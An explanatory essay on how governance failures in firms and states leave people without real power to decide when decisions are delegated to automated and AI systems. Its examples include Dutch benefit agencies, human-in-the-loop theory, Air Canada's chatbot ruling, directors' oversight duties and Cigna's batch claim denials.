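# How governance failures in firms and states can leave people no room to decide when AI is deployed

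## What it means for people to have no room to decide

Firms, public bodies and armed forces use software, increasingly built on artificial intelligence (AI), for decisions that employees and officials used to make, such as who gets a loan or a benefit, which applicant gets an interview, and which tax return to check more closely. Delegation means giving a system a decision that a person used to make. A board may order it, or it may happen gradually over several years as staff get used to accepting the system's answer. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, as distinct from the company that built it.

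Much delegation is harmless, and some is a clear improvement. It becomes a problem when people lose their room to decide, meaning their real ability to reach and enforce a different outcome from the one the system proposes or carries out. An organisation can take that ability away while leaving every job title and signature in place. Whether people keep it matters more than how advanced the system is. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decided 77% of Dutch child-benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens submit each year, largely by applying programmed rules to data that other organisations had already collected.

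People can lack room to decide in three different situations. In the first, the decision is automated, which means it takes effect without a person judging the individual case. For example, a camera photographs a speeding car, a computer works out the fine, and the letter goes out.

Sometimes a person takes part but cannot change the outcome. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power over how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

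Sometimes people control the rules but can't decide individual cases. A ministry sets the income threshold and the formula and can change both next year, but nobody there can help a claimant whom the formula treats absurdly today. Speeding fines may be another example, if someone still reviews what the cameras and the computer produce and has the authority to change the rules.

People who work for the deployer or govern it need room to decide, and so do the people subject to its decisions, such as the claimant or the driver. Ji (2026) objects in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human control usually centres on the professional and neglects the person being judged. An appeal can connect the two by bringing an official back into the case.

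### From officials who judge cases to officials who design systems

The shift began long before present-day AI. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces it through two Dutch agencies. It starts with what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats, public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what those citizens get. Officials who awarded student grants used to estimate the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They also gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw an applicant arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

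The student grants office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Each time it automated a step, it had to standardise the earlier ones. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in great detail, and form processors replaced the officials. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. A person assessed an application only if the student lodged an objection. From about 1996 students increasingly entered their own data, so the form processors began to disappear too, and the agency moved towards a system-level bureaucracy, whose staff build and link systems, manage production, or handle questions and complaints.

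Traffic fines changed in the same way, but faster. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. The Netherlands then built a central collection system and moved these offences from criminal to administrative law, under a new law that no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

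Bovens and Zouridis saw benefits as well as losses when officials have less room to decide. They cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems supported them fully. The same research found that most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. They therefore suggest that the screen-level arrangement, in which a person and a machine share the case, may be the worst of the three.

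They worried that discretion had passed to programmers and system designers. A programmer cannot code a vague statutory term without first deciding what it means. The designers of the student grants system decided how to treat travel expenses in this way, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. Ministers and members of parliament had approved the budgets and the changes to the regulations, but there was never an explicit debate about whether the transformation was desirable. More recently, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, traced similar decisions made behind the scenes when a Polish algorithm for profiling unemployed people was developed.

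However, Zouridis and colleagues point to later studies in which front-line staff kept some discretion, partly because they still controlled what went into the system. Some of their judgment had moved to that step, where it was harder to see.

### In the loop and on the loop

Most discussions of people's role in such systems use two phrases. With a "human in the loop", a person must approve a decision before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene.

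The "loop" in "human in the loop" is a metaphor from control engineering, where signals run from a machine's sensors to a controller and instructions run back. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the metaphor suits decision systems badly, because nothing comparable flows back once an agency has refused a benefit. They also think its vagueness is convenient, because a vendor can announce a "human in the loop" without saying what that human can do.

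Baum and Laux (2026) keep the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" but define them by cause and effect in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person is in the loop, like a gate, if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, like someone at a switch, if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. A rough test is whether decisions would stop if the person stayed at home. If so, the person is in the loop; otherwise, they are at most on it.

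A well-known scale of automation places two arrangements next to each other. In one, the computer acts if a person approves. In the other, it acts unless a person vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux point out that the person's role differs in kind between the two. If that person is off sick, requiring approval blocks every decision, while relying on a veto lets every decision through.

Correction can also come at different times. Someone watching live can stop a decision in progress, whereas someone who reads the logs every Friday can only improve later decisions. Baum and Laux add "anticipatory control", in which people set limits before the system runs. For example, a driver cannot correct automatic emergency braking in the moment, but a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity in advance. That person controls the rules but not individual cases. Baum and Laux count this as control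 only if people can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits, rather than just design it once.

An approval gate does not guarantee oversight, because the person whose approval is required may have no effect on what is decided. If a clerk clicks "approve" on every file, each decision depends on her click, but the results would be the same if approval were automatic. Oversight requires that her presence would probably have changed a wrong decision. Baum and Laux accordingly reserve the word "overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor consciously and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce the risks. The clerk does not meet that standard, even though her approval is formally required, while a supervisor on the loop may meet it even after a month without intervening. Legal tests that look for a person in the decision chain can therefore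 be satisfied where there is no oversight.

Baum and Laux go further and define oversight as a corrective role, so an official who both approves each case and checks the system holds two roles. This distinction is partly a matter of wording, but the practical point is sound. Someone who helps run a process is poorly placed to judge it, and an independent reviewer elsewhere in the organisation can provide some of the detachment that person lacks.

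The on-the-loop position will probably become more common. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop. One, speaking about the energy industry, described gradually releasing the human as confidence in the system grows.

### What a person needs in order to oversee a system

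A person's position alone does little to determine whether they have room to decide. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They propose four conditions for a person to achieve this, each necessary and together sufficient.

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does an objection that everyone ignores by default.
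- Epistemic access, or access to the relevant information: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would avert it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the person can choose any course of action in the situation and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can destroy this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risks and gives other people's interests suitable weight. A recruiter whose job is both to pick the strongest candidates and to correct unfairness may find the two aims in conflict.

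How much of each condition is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while a committee that receives computer-ranked university applications may need only the freedom to disregard the ranking. The design of the work also affects these conditions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists twenty minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about fifteen seconds per answer. Participants often went through the answers one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

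A person has room to decide, roughly, when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Whether they use it well depends on fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues also argue that the same three conditions make someone morally responsible. If they are right, an organisation cannot make someone responsible just by writing their name on a form. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to managers. Under its test, an outcome cannot be traced back to a manager as the responsible person if that manager neither understands the system nor can change it.

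People with no room to decide seem to sense it. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The finding is about perceived responsibility, so it doesn't show how well either group would have prevented a crash.

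### The same benefits system in four offices

An invented example shows how some of the conditions can be met without others. A benefits agency uses the same system in four offices to work out whether to grant or refuse each claim. One claimant's employer has just paid her three months of overdue wages at once. The system treats the total as her normal monthly income, so its result is a refusal. The payslip on file shows that the payment covered three months.

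One office gives its officer twenty minutes per claim and lets her reject the system's proposal. She opens the payslip, sees the arrears and grants the benefit. Her decision is an override, a human decision that rejects or changes what the system proposed or did. All four conditions hold at least well enough for this claim.

An officer in another office has the same screen and the same working button, but only eight seconds per claim. She has time to read the name and the proposed outcome, and she approves the refusal. She can clear 3,150 claims in a seven-hour day, while the colleague with twenty minutes per claim can clear 21, so management has an obvious reason to prefer the shorter time. She formally keeps her causal power, but she lacks epistemic access because she has no time to read the payslip. More time would not solve the whole problem, since people are also prone to automation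 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

The next officer has her twenty minutes back, but the agency marks her down for every override. She finds the arrears, understands the mistake and approves the refusal anyway. It is debatable which condition has failed. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, and an override that leads to a worse appraisal is still a real option. On that reading, the penalty has undermined the condition on intentions. They describe a similar effect where staff must file a report after each override. The EDPS restates the four conditions with "agency" in place of self-control, and counts fear of the consequences as a lack of agency. The first reading seems more exact when the penalty is a bad appraisal, but if it were dismissal, it would be odd to say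 that she still had much room to decide.

In the last office, no officer decides claims. The office sends refusals by post, and an official looks at a claim only if the claimant objects. So there is nobody to whom the four conditions could apply, at least in the individual case.

Nominal review is approval that exists on paper but has little or no effect on outcomes. An auditor who checked just for a human in the loop would fail only the office with no officer, even though the claimant gets the same wrong answer from the hurried officer and the penalised officer.

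Clerks in Polish job centres had little room to overrule an algorithm. From 2014 it sorted unemployed people into three profiles using 24 data points, and the profile determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could refuse the result, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that early figures showed them doing so in just under 1 case in 100, mostly because they lacked time but also because they feared their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor notes that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

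A low override rate proves little by itself, because staff have no reason to overrule a system that is right. In Poland, however, 44% of local job centres said in the government's own evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The rate may also understate what clerks did, since *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found officials working around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

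### What governance means, and when it fails

Somebody else set the conditions for each of the four officers, by imposing the time limit, designing the appraisal or abolishing the post. Governance means the arrangements that determine who may hand a decision to a system, who can stop or correct it, and who answers for the result.

Inside a firm or an agency, these arrangements are mostly mundane. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks whether the organisation has documented roles and escalation procedures, whether the job description explicitly mentions overriding the system, and whether operators have a maximum workload per shift. It also asks whether an operator can halt the whole system without risk of reprisal. The workload limit would have helped the officer who had eight seconds, and the protection from reprisal is close to what her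 penalised colleague needed.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight has to be set up deliberately. Somebody has to assign it, train people for it and give them a place in the organisation. Several people can share it. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects a single report, a system designer watches for declining performance across many reports, and a compliance officer can order the hospital to have the model retrained.

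A state governs automated decisions in its own agencies and makes rules for other deployers. Legislation, the executive hierarchy, and the courts are the traditional controls on its agencies. Bovens and Zouridis observe that these controls developed to discipline officials who judged cases, and that system designers largely escape them. They propose that parliament should be able to check how agencies translate law into software, that hardship clauses should let citizens raise circumstances the program doesn't take into account, and that agencies should publish their decision trees.

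In Poland, the older controls worked, but late. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the government had breached the constitution, because the scope of the data used for profiling should have been set by an act of parliament. The government then moved to abolish the system, more than four years after the reform that introduced it. Rules for other deployers can be fragile because they can change quickly. One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, who worked on defence surveillance, said that national law kept a human responsible for lethal decisions, and expected that law to change rapidly in an active conflict.

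Governance fails when people lose room to decide and nobody with the authority to give it up chose to do so, or when an organisation presents someone as being in control but withholds the means of control. It also fails when those who did choose can no longer go back, for instance because the organisation has kept no fallback, meaning the staff, skills and procedures to do the work without the system. Automating a decision is not in itself a failure of governance, since a parliament may decide openly that a computer should handle speeding fines, provide an appeal, and check the results. Nor does a single bad outcome show a failure, since people with ample room to decide make mistakes too. By this standard, the office with no officer can be better governed than the office with eight seconds, provided that somebody checks its results and a claimant can reach an official with the power to change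 them.

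## How firms hand decisions to AI without settling who is responsible

In a firm, whoever sets a time limit or designs an appraisal uses authority given from above. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces that authority from the board to the customer. The board sets the strategy, and management turns it into objectives, rules and procedures. Front-line staff apply the rules and use their own judgment where the rules are unclear or don't cover a case. A compliance team checks on them, and internal auditors report independently to the board.

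A machine-learning system can replace the staff at the bottom of this chain. A bank that wants to automate loan approvals gives its developers the transaction records of past borrowers and an objective, such as long-term profit. The developers train a model to estimate how likely a new applicant is to repay, and the system uses that estimate to grant or refuse the loan. Since no person wrote the rules it applies, managers and auditors may be unable to read them, and auditors can no longer ask a loan officer for her reasons. Managers also have to state their objectives much more precisely, because the system can't use common sense to fill gaps in its instructions as staff did.

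Caetano and colleagues consider many of the resulting risks unintended, typically by-products of weak governance rather than risks that anyone knowingly took in the hope of a reward.

### From a pilot to dependence

A firm can automate frontline decisions without ever deciding to do so. A hypothetical home insurer has 30 claims handlers, who each decide 20 claims a day. The head of claims starts a pilot of a tool that reads each claim and drafts a decision. The purchasing department asks about price and data security. If it also asked which decisions the tool will make, the answer for now would be "none", because handlers still decide every claim. The contract is too small to need the board's approval.

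Firms sometimes start using AI without a purchase to review. Pinsent Masons' *AI governance gap ‘widening’, warns new white paper* summarises research by that law firm and the consultancy Mozaic. They found that some companies encourage employees to experiment with AI, and that it enters everyday work far faster than managers realise. Both firms sell advice on this problem, so they have a reason to stress it, but it is plausible that AI spreads this way.

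Firms can also hand decisions to AI through default settings. Suppose the insurer's vendor releases an update that lets the system settle or refuse claims below £1,000 by itself unless the insurer switches the feature off. An IT administrator could ask whether the head of claims has agreed to this, but no rule requires it, and the insurer accepts the change by doing nothing.

Anthropic recently made a similar change to a default in Claude Code, its AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, users previously had to approve many of the agent's actions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that from 14 August new sessions on several plans would start in a mode where an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Administrators could set a different default. Large corporate customers had to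 opt in at first, but Anthropic planned to change their default too, after notifying them.

The new default may be safer for most users. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while the automated check stopped 89%. But customers who did nothing went from having a human in the loop to having, at most, a human on the loop, and the vendor made that choice.

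Users also widen permissions themselves. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking, and nearly all of these users had a rule that allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises as they gain experience.

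At the insurer, a team leader who has seen no errors for six months raises the limit on claims the system can settle from £1,000 to £5,000. She would probably need a signature to let a junior colleague settle claims of that size, but for the system she only changes a number in a settings menu. Her manager could ask whether the firm wants the system to decide these claims, but nobody has told the manager that the limit matters.

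The remaining steps rest more on reasoning than on measurement. Over two years, 20 of the 30 handlers leave, and the finance director doesn't replace them because the system now deals with most claims. Someone at the budget meeting could ask who would decide those claims if the insurer had to switch the system off. But the cuts are certain to save money, the insurer may never have to switch the system off, and rival insurers may be making the same cuts.

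By then the insurer depends on the system. It still receives 600 claims a day, but its ten remaining handlers can decide only 200, so without the system it would fall behind by 400 claims every day. The directors could ask for a trial day without it, but they have little reason to, because their reports show lower costs and faster settlements. The system now decides two-thirds of the claims, and nobody approved that at any meeting.

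People who notice the problem may also keep quiet. Caetano and colleagues learned from risk and compliance practitioners that many organisations have tacit incentives to under-report risk.

### What the largest companies disclose

If large companies routinely considered which decisions they were handing to AI, one might expect some to say so publicly. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined what companies publish about AI risks. The researchers, most of them at MIT's FutureTech group, took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 public documents, mostly in January and February 2026, including an annual report from every company. A language model searched the documents for passages acknowledging any of 24 AI risks, and human reviewers checked the result for each company and each risk.

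Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk at all. For the largest 1,000, the researchers estimate 62%.

One of the 24 risks is "loss of human agency", which includes people delegating key decisions to AI systems and AI decisions that reduce human control. Only four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged it, compared with 41 that acknowledged discrimination. All four were in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. None of the 100 randomly drawn companies acknowledged it, so the estimate for the largest 1,000 is 0.4% (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 3.1%). In a companion survey, AI risk experts rated deployers' responsibility for addressing this risk at 4.2 out of 5 on average.

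A company may have internal controls that its public documents don't mention. A bank, for example, may have strict rules about what its systems can decide and see no reason to publish them. Other companies may acknowledge the risk and do nothing about it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, slightly more than the 68 that acknowledged a risk. They rarely explained which risk a measure addressed. A company that promises "human oversight" may be worried about losing control of decisions without saying so.

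Saeri and colleagues accept that they probably underestimated how well companies manage AI risks. They invited companies to correct the record, but only 16 replied. Their sample also leaves out developers that were not publicly traded, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The study still establishes that outsiders usually cannot tell from a large company's publications whether anyone there has considered the loss of human decision-making.

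Unsettled responsibility for AI decisions matters more as AI spreads. Saeri and colleagues cite US Census Bureau figures showing that AI use among US companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% by August, compared with 22% across all US businesses. These figures count any use of AI, so they don't measure how many companies have delegated decisions to it.

### Who takes the blame when the system is wrong

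Suppose the insurer's system wrongly refuses a claim for a burst pipe. One company developed the underlying model, and a vendor built the claims tool on it. The insurer, as deployer, set the limits, and a handler, as operator, watched the screen. The developer can reply that it never intended the model for insurance claims, and the vendor can reply that the insurer chose the settings. The insurer can point out that it relied on the vendor's accuracy figures, and the handler can point out that they had hundreds of other claims to watch.

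These may all be honest answers, because control is divided. Saeri and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a vision model to diagnose skin cancer and a retailer that uses the same model to process returned goods. Each controls how it deploys the model but had no control over how the developer trained it.

In practice, an injured customer may simply sue the company that deployed the AI. Bednarz and Bennett, in *AI risks, failures and consequences*, describe a US class action filed in 2022 against the insurer State Farm. The plaintiffs allege that automated claims processing subjected Black homeowners to more scrutiny than white homeowners. Other companies supplied State Farm's fraud-detection tools, but the case is against State Farm.

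The public often blames one person when an automated system fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the title term for a person who takes the blame for such a failure despite having had limited control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest human operator takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation.

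One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. This made the accident worse, and newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about a pipe that kept clogging and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

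Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and primary control had passed to the pilots, who raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on this model, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had worked correctly, so any failure had to be the pilots'.

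In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had misidentified her, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking while it was driving. That braking would probably have stopped the car in time. The local police chief soon told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Video showed the driver glancing down shortly before the crash, so she bore some of the blame. But the people who chose to run the car without its automatic braking had at least as much influence over the outcome.

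Elish does not think this happens in every automated system. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the story became public, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. The few well-known accidents she studied show how blame can shift to an operator, but not how often it does. She also studied press coverage and public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Still, the benefits officer with eight seconds per claim is an obvious candidate for blame, because her name is on the refusal and the person who set her time limit is much harder to find.

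Sometimes nobody takes the blame for a decision. Dan Davies, a former banking regulator who wrote *The Unaccountability Machine*, calls the cause an "accountability sink". In a Salon interview, *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he defines it as a social, organisational, legal or managerial mechanism that creates a decision with no identifiable human owner. Working Library's *Unaccountability machine* gives the example of a hotel where an executive cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts, and a guest later arrives to find that the room isn't ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but not a room, and neither the clerk nor the guest can reach the executive. Davies argues that an accountability sink must prevent the affected person's feedback from changing how the system operates.

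Davies began his book intending to condemn such arrangements but changed his mind after about a year. He concluded that a modern economy is too complicated for individuals to make every decision and answer for it personally. People also want some decision-makers, such as judges, to follow written rules rather than personal preference. In his view, the greatest need is to rebuild a way for people at the bottom of a system to reach those who make decisions about it.

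On that view, whether the insurer's automated refusals are a bad sink depends largely on whether a complaint about the burst pipe reaches somebody who can pay the claim and correct the rule behind the refusal. If complaints only reach a handler who can do neither, the customer faces an accountability sink. The handler may also become a moral crumple zone if the case makes the news and the insurer points out that she was monitoring the system.

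### The Air Canada ruling

A firm cannot count on the law to let it shift responsibility onto its software. Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about reduced bereavement fares when he was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral. The airline later refused his application for a partial refund. Business Law Today reports that Air Canada admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

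Air Canada denied liability for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In 2024 the case came before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The tribunal said the airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The chatbot was interactive, but it was still part of Air Canada's website.

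According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, essentially the difference between the two fares. Bednarz and Bennett put the total at C$812.02 and note that misleading advice from a bank's chatbot could do much more harm.

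The ruling is a modest precedent. It came from a tribunal whose decisions do not bind the courts, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. It also concerned false information from a chatbot, not a system that had itself refused a refund. The ruling makes clear which company a customer can pursue, but it does not settle who inside Air Canada should have checked the chatbot.

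### What directors owe

Under company law, directors have the final responsibility for supervising the business. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a director's duty of oversight is named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. According to Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026), directors may be liable if they utterly failed to set up any system for getting information to the board, or set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, so carelessness is not enough.

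In 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to the ice cream maker Blue Bell killed three people. Food safety was critical to a company with a single product, yet the board had no committee for it and no process for management to report on it. Board minutes showed no discussion of food safety, even though managers had received positive listeria tests. On these facts, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the shareholders' claim to proceed in 2019.

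In a 2025 decision about the pharmaceutical company Teligent, a Delaware court held that a board does not meet its minimum duty of oversight if managers can choose whether and when to tell it about compliance problems. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* adds that claims against two senior officers could also proceed because compliance was among their responsibilities. The invented insurer looks vulnerable under the court's standard because its directors know only what the head of claims chooses to tell them about the claims system. The duty is strictest for risks central to the business, which include claims decisions at an insurer but probably not a chatbot that answers questions about fares at an airline.

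Shareholders rarely win an oversight claim, known as a Caremark claim, once a board has a working reporting system. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes Chancellor Allen, who called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". In August 2026 a Delaware court dismissed one over the door plug that blew out of a Boeing aircraft in January 2024. Shareholders alleged that directors and officers had ignored dozens of warnings, but the court found that the board had robust reporting mechanisms and had exercised its business judgment about the risks, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026).

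How far this duty applies to AI is still debated. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the legal standard stays the same. In his view, directors must make a good-faith effort to find out what role a model plays in monitoring the firm's risks, have someone test and review it, and make sure that problems reach the right people, but they need not understand its internal mechanics. Delaware law lets directors rely on competent experts, but Matera does not think that covers a board that adopts a system and never looks at it again.

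Matera also points out that firms increasingly use AI to monitor compliance and filter internal complaints. A model can therefore determine which warnings directors see, and they cannot consciously ignore a warning that never reached them. He argues that signs of failure in the monitoring system should count as warnings too. For example, if the number of alerts falls while regulators' inquiries and whistleblower complaints continue, the board should ask why.

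Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) wrote in May, in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, that no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about the oversight of AI risk. A later lawsuit, reported in Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, accuses the board of Google's parent company of ignoring warnings about AI. The suit concerns training data, such as creative works and voiceprints, so it is unlikely to settle what duties directors have when they let a system make decisions.

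Even a strong Caremark duty would do little directly for the customer with the burst pipe. Directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, and they could satisfy it by reading careful quarterly reports on a system that refuses claims with no person involved. The duty concerns what the board knows and doesn't require anyone to have room to decide an individual case.

Australian law is stricter on directors in one respect. Bednarz and Bennett explain that directors can be liable for failing to take reasonable care over a foreseeable risk of harm to the company, including harm to its reputation. A regulator need not prove bad faith or an actual loss. Boards of banks and insurers must also make sure their firms manage the risks of outsourcing important activities, which Bednarz and Bennett take to include using another company's AI.

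But directors can still argue that nobody told them. In 2020 the Australian bank Westpac received a A$1.3 billion penalty for failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. An external review concluded that the board's processes had been adequate and that management had sometimes given it misleading or incomplete information. The reviewers wrote that "What was not known by management could not be provided". Bednarz and Bennett argue that the board is responsible for getting the information it needs, so management's failure may be the directors' failure too. The insurer's directors might try the same defence over a limit that a team leader changed in a settings menu.

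## Why a person who must approve each decision may decide nothing

A firm can respond to unclear responsibility by requiring a person to approve every decision. Whether that person has any room to decide depends partly on how many decisions arrive each day and how many people check them.

### How much time each case gets

The average time available for each case is a simple division:

seconds per case = (reviewers × review seconds per reviewer per day) ÷ cases per day

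Suppose a company's system proposes 20,000 decisions a day, and ten reviewers each spend six hours a day checking them. Together they have 216,000 seconds, or 10.8 seconds per decision. That is little more than the hurried benefits officer's eight seconds, and far too short to read a medical file. The company would need 278 reviewers to give every decision five minutes.

Suppose also that the system is wrong in 5% of cases, which makes 1,000 wrong decisions a day. If the reviewers catch 60% of them, 400 still take effect, and if they catch only 20%, 800 do. Both detection rates are assumptions, but real ones can be lower. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate 864 errors would get through. Checking a coding agent's commands is different work from checking insurance claims, so that figure is only a warning. The calculation also ignores correct decisions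 that a hurried reviewer changes by mistake.

The company might do better by reviewing fewer cases. If its reviewers looked only at the 2,000 riskiest, they would have 108 seconds for each. Suppose those cases contain half the errors and, with the extra time, the reviewers catch 80% of them. They would correct 400 errors a day, twice as many as if they reviewed all 20,000 cases and caught 20% of the errors. However, the other 18,000 decisions would be automated, and the 500 errors among them would take effect without review.

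### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

At Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, doctors reportedly spent far less than 10.8 seconds on each decision, averaging 1.2 seconds on each of the more than 300,000 requests for payment they denied over two months in 2022. The figures come from an investigation that ProPublica published with The Capitol Forum in March 2023, based on internal company records and interviews with former staff. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

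Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It used a fixed list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses, not a model trained on data. If a claim didn't match the list, the system marked it for denial. A medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims, then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took about ten seconds. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases. One of them rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which is about 40 hours' work at the average speed of about 1.2 seconds per claim.

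Cigna had a financial reason, beyond the growing number of claims, to keep its doctors' reviews brief. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reviewing the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. For cheaper claims, paying cost Cigna less than reviewing. In 2014 the company considered adding to the list a nerve test that it had always paid for without review. It estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refused claim. On those figures, the change would save money only if nobody properly reviewed the refusals.

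Nobody examined these claims before or after the change, but the change shifted the cost of mistakes from Cigna to patients, who had to appeal if a claim was wrongly denied. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said these reviews happened after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from receiving care. The records the journalists saw are good evidence of how many claims Cigna denied and how fast, but they don't show how many of those denials were wrong.

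Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The company argued that its doctors used the algorithm and therefore made the decisions themselves, as its insurance plans promised. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). If a plan says that a medical director determines what is medically necessary, Cigna cannot read it as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that, as alleged, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

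At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The judge therefore rejected the view that nominal review would fulfill Cigna's promise, but did not establish what Cigna's doctors did. The judge looked at evidence on one factual question and agreed with Cigna that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim go through PxDx. Those three could not pursue the parts of the suit about the algorithm.

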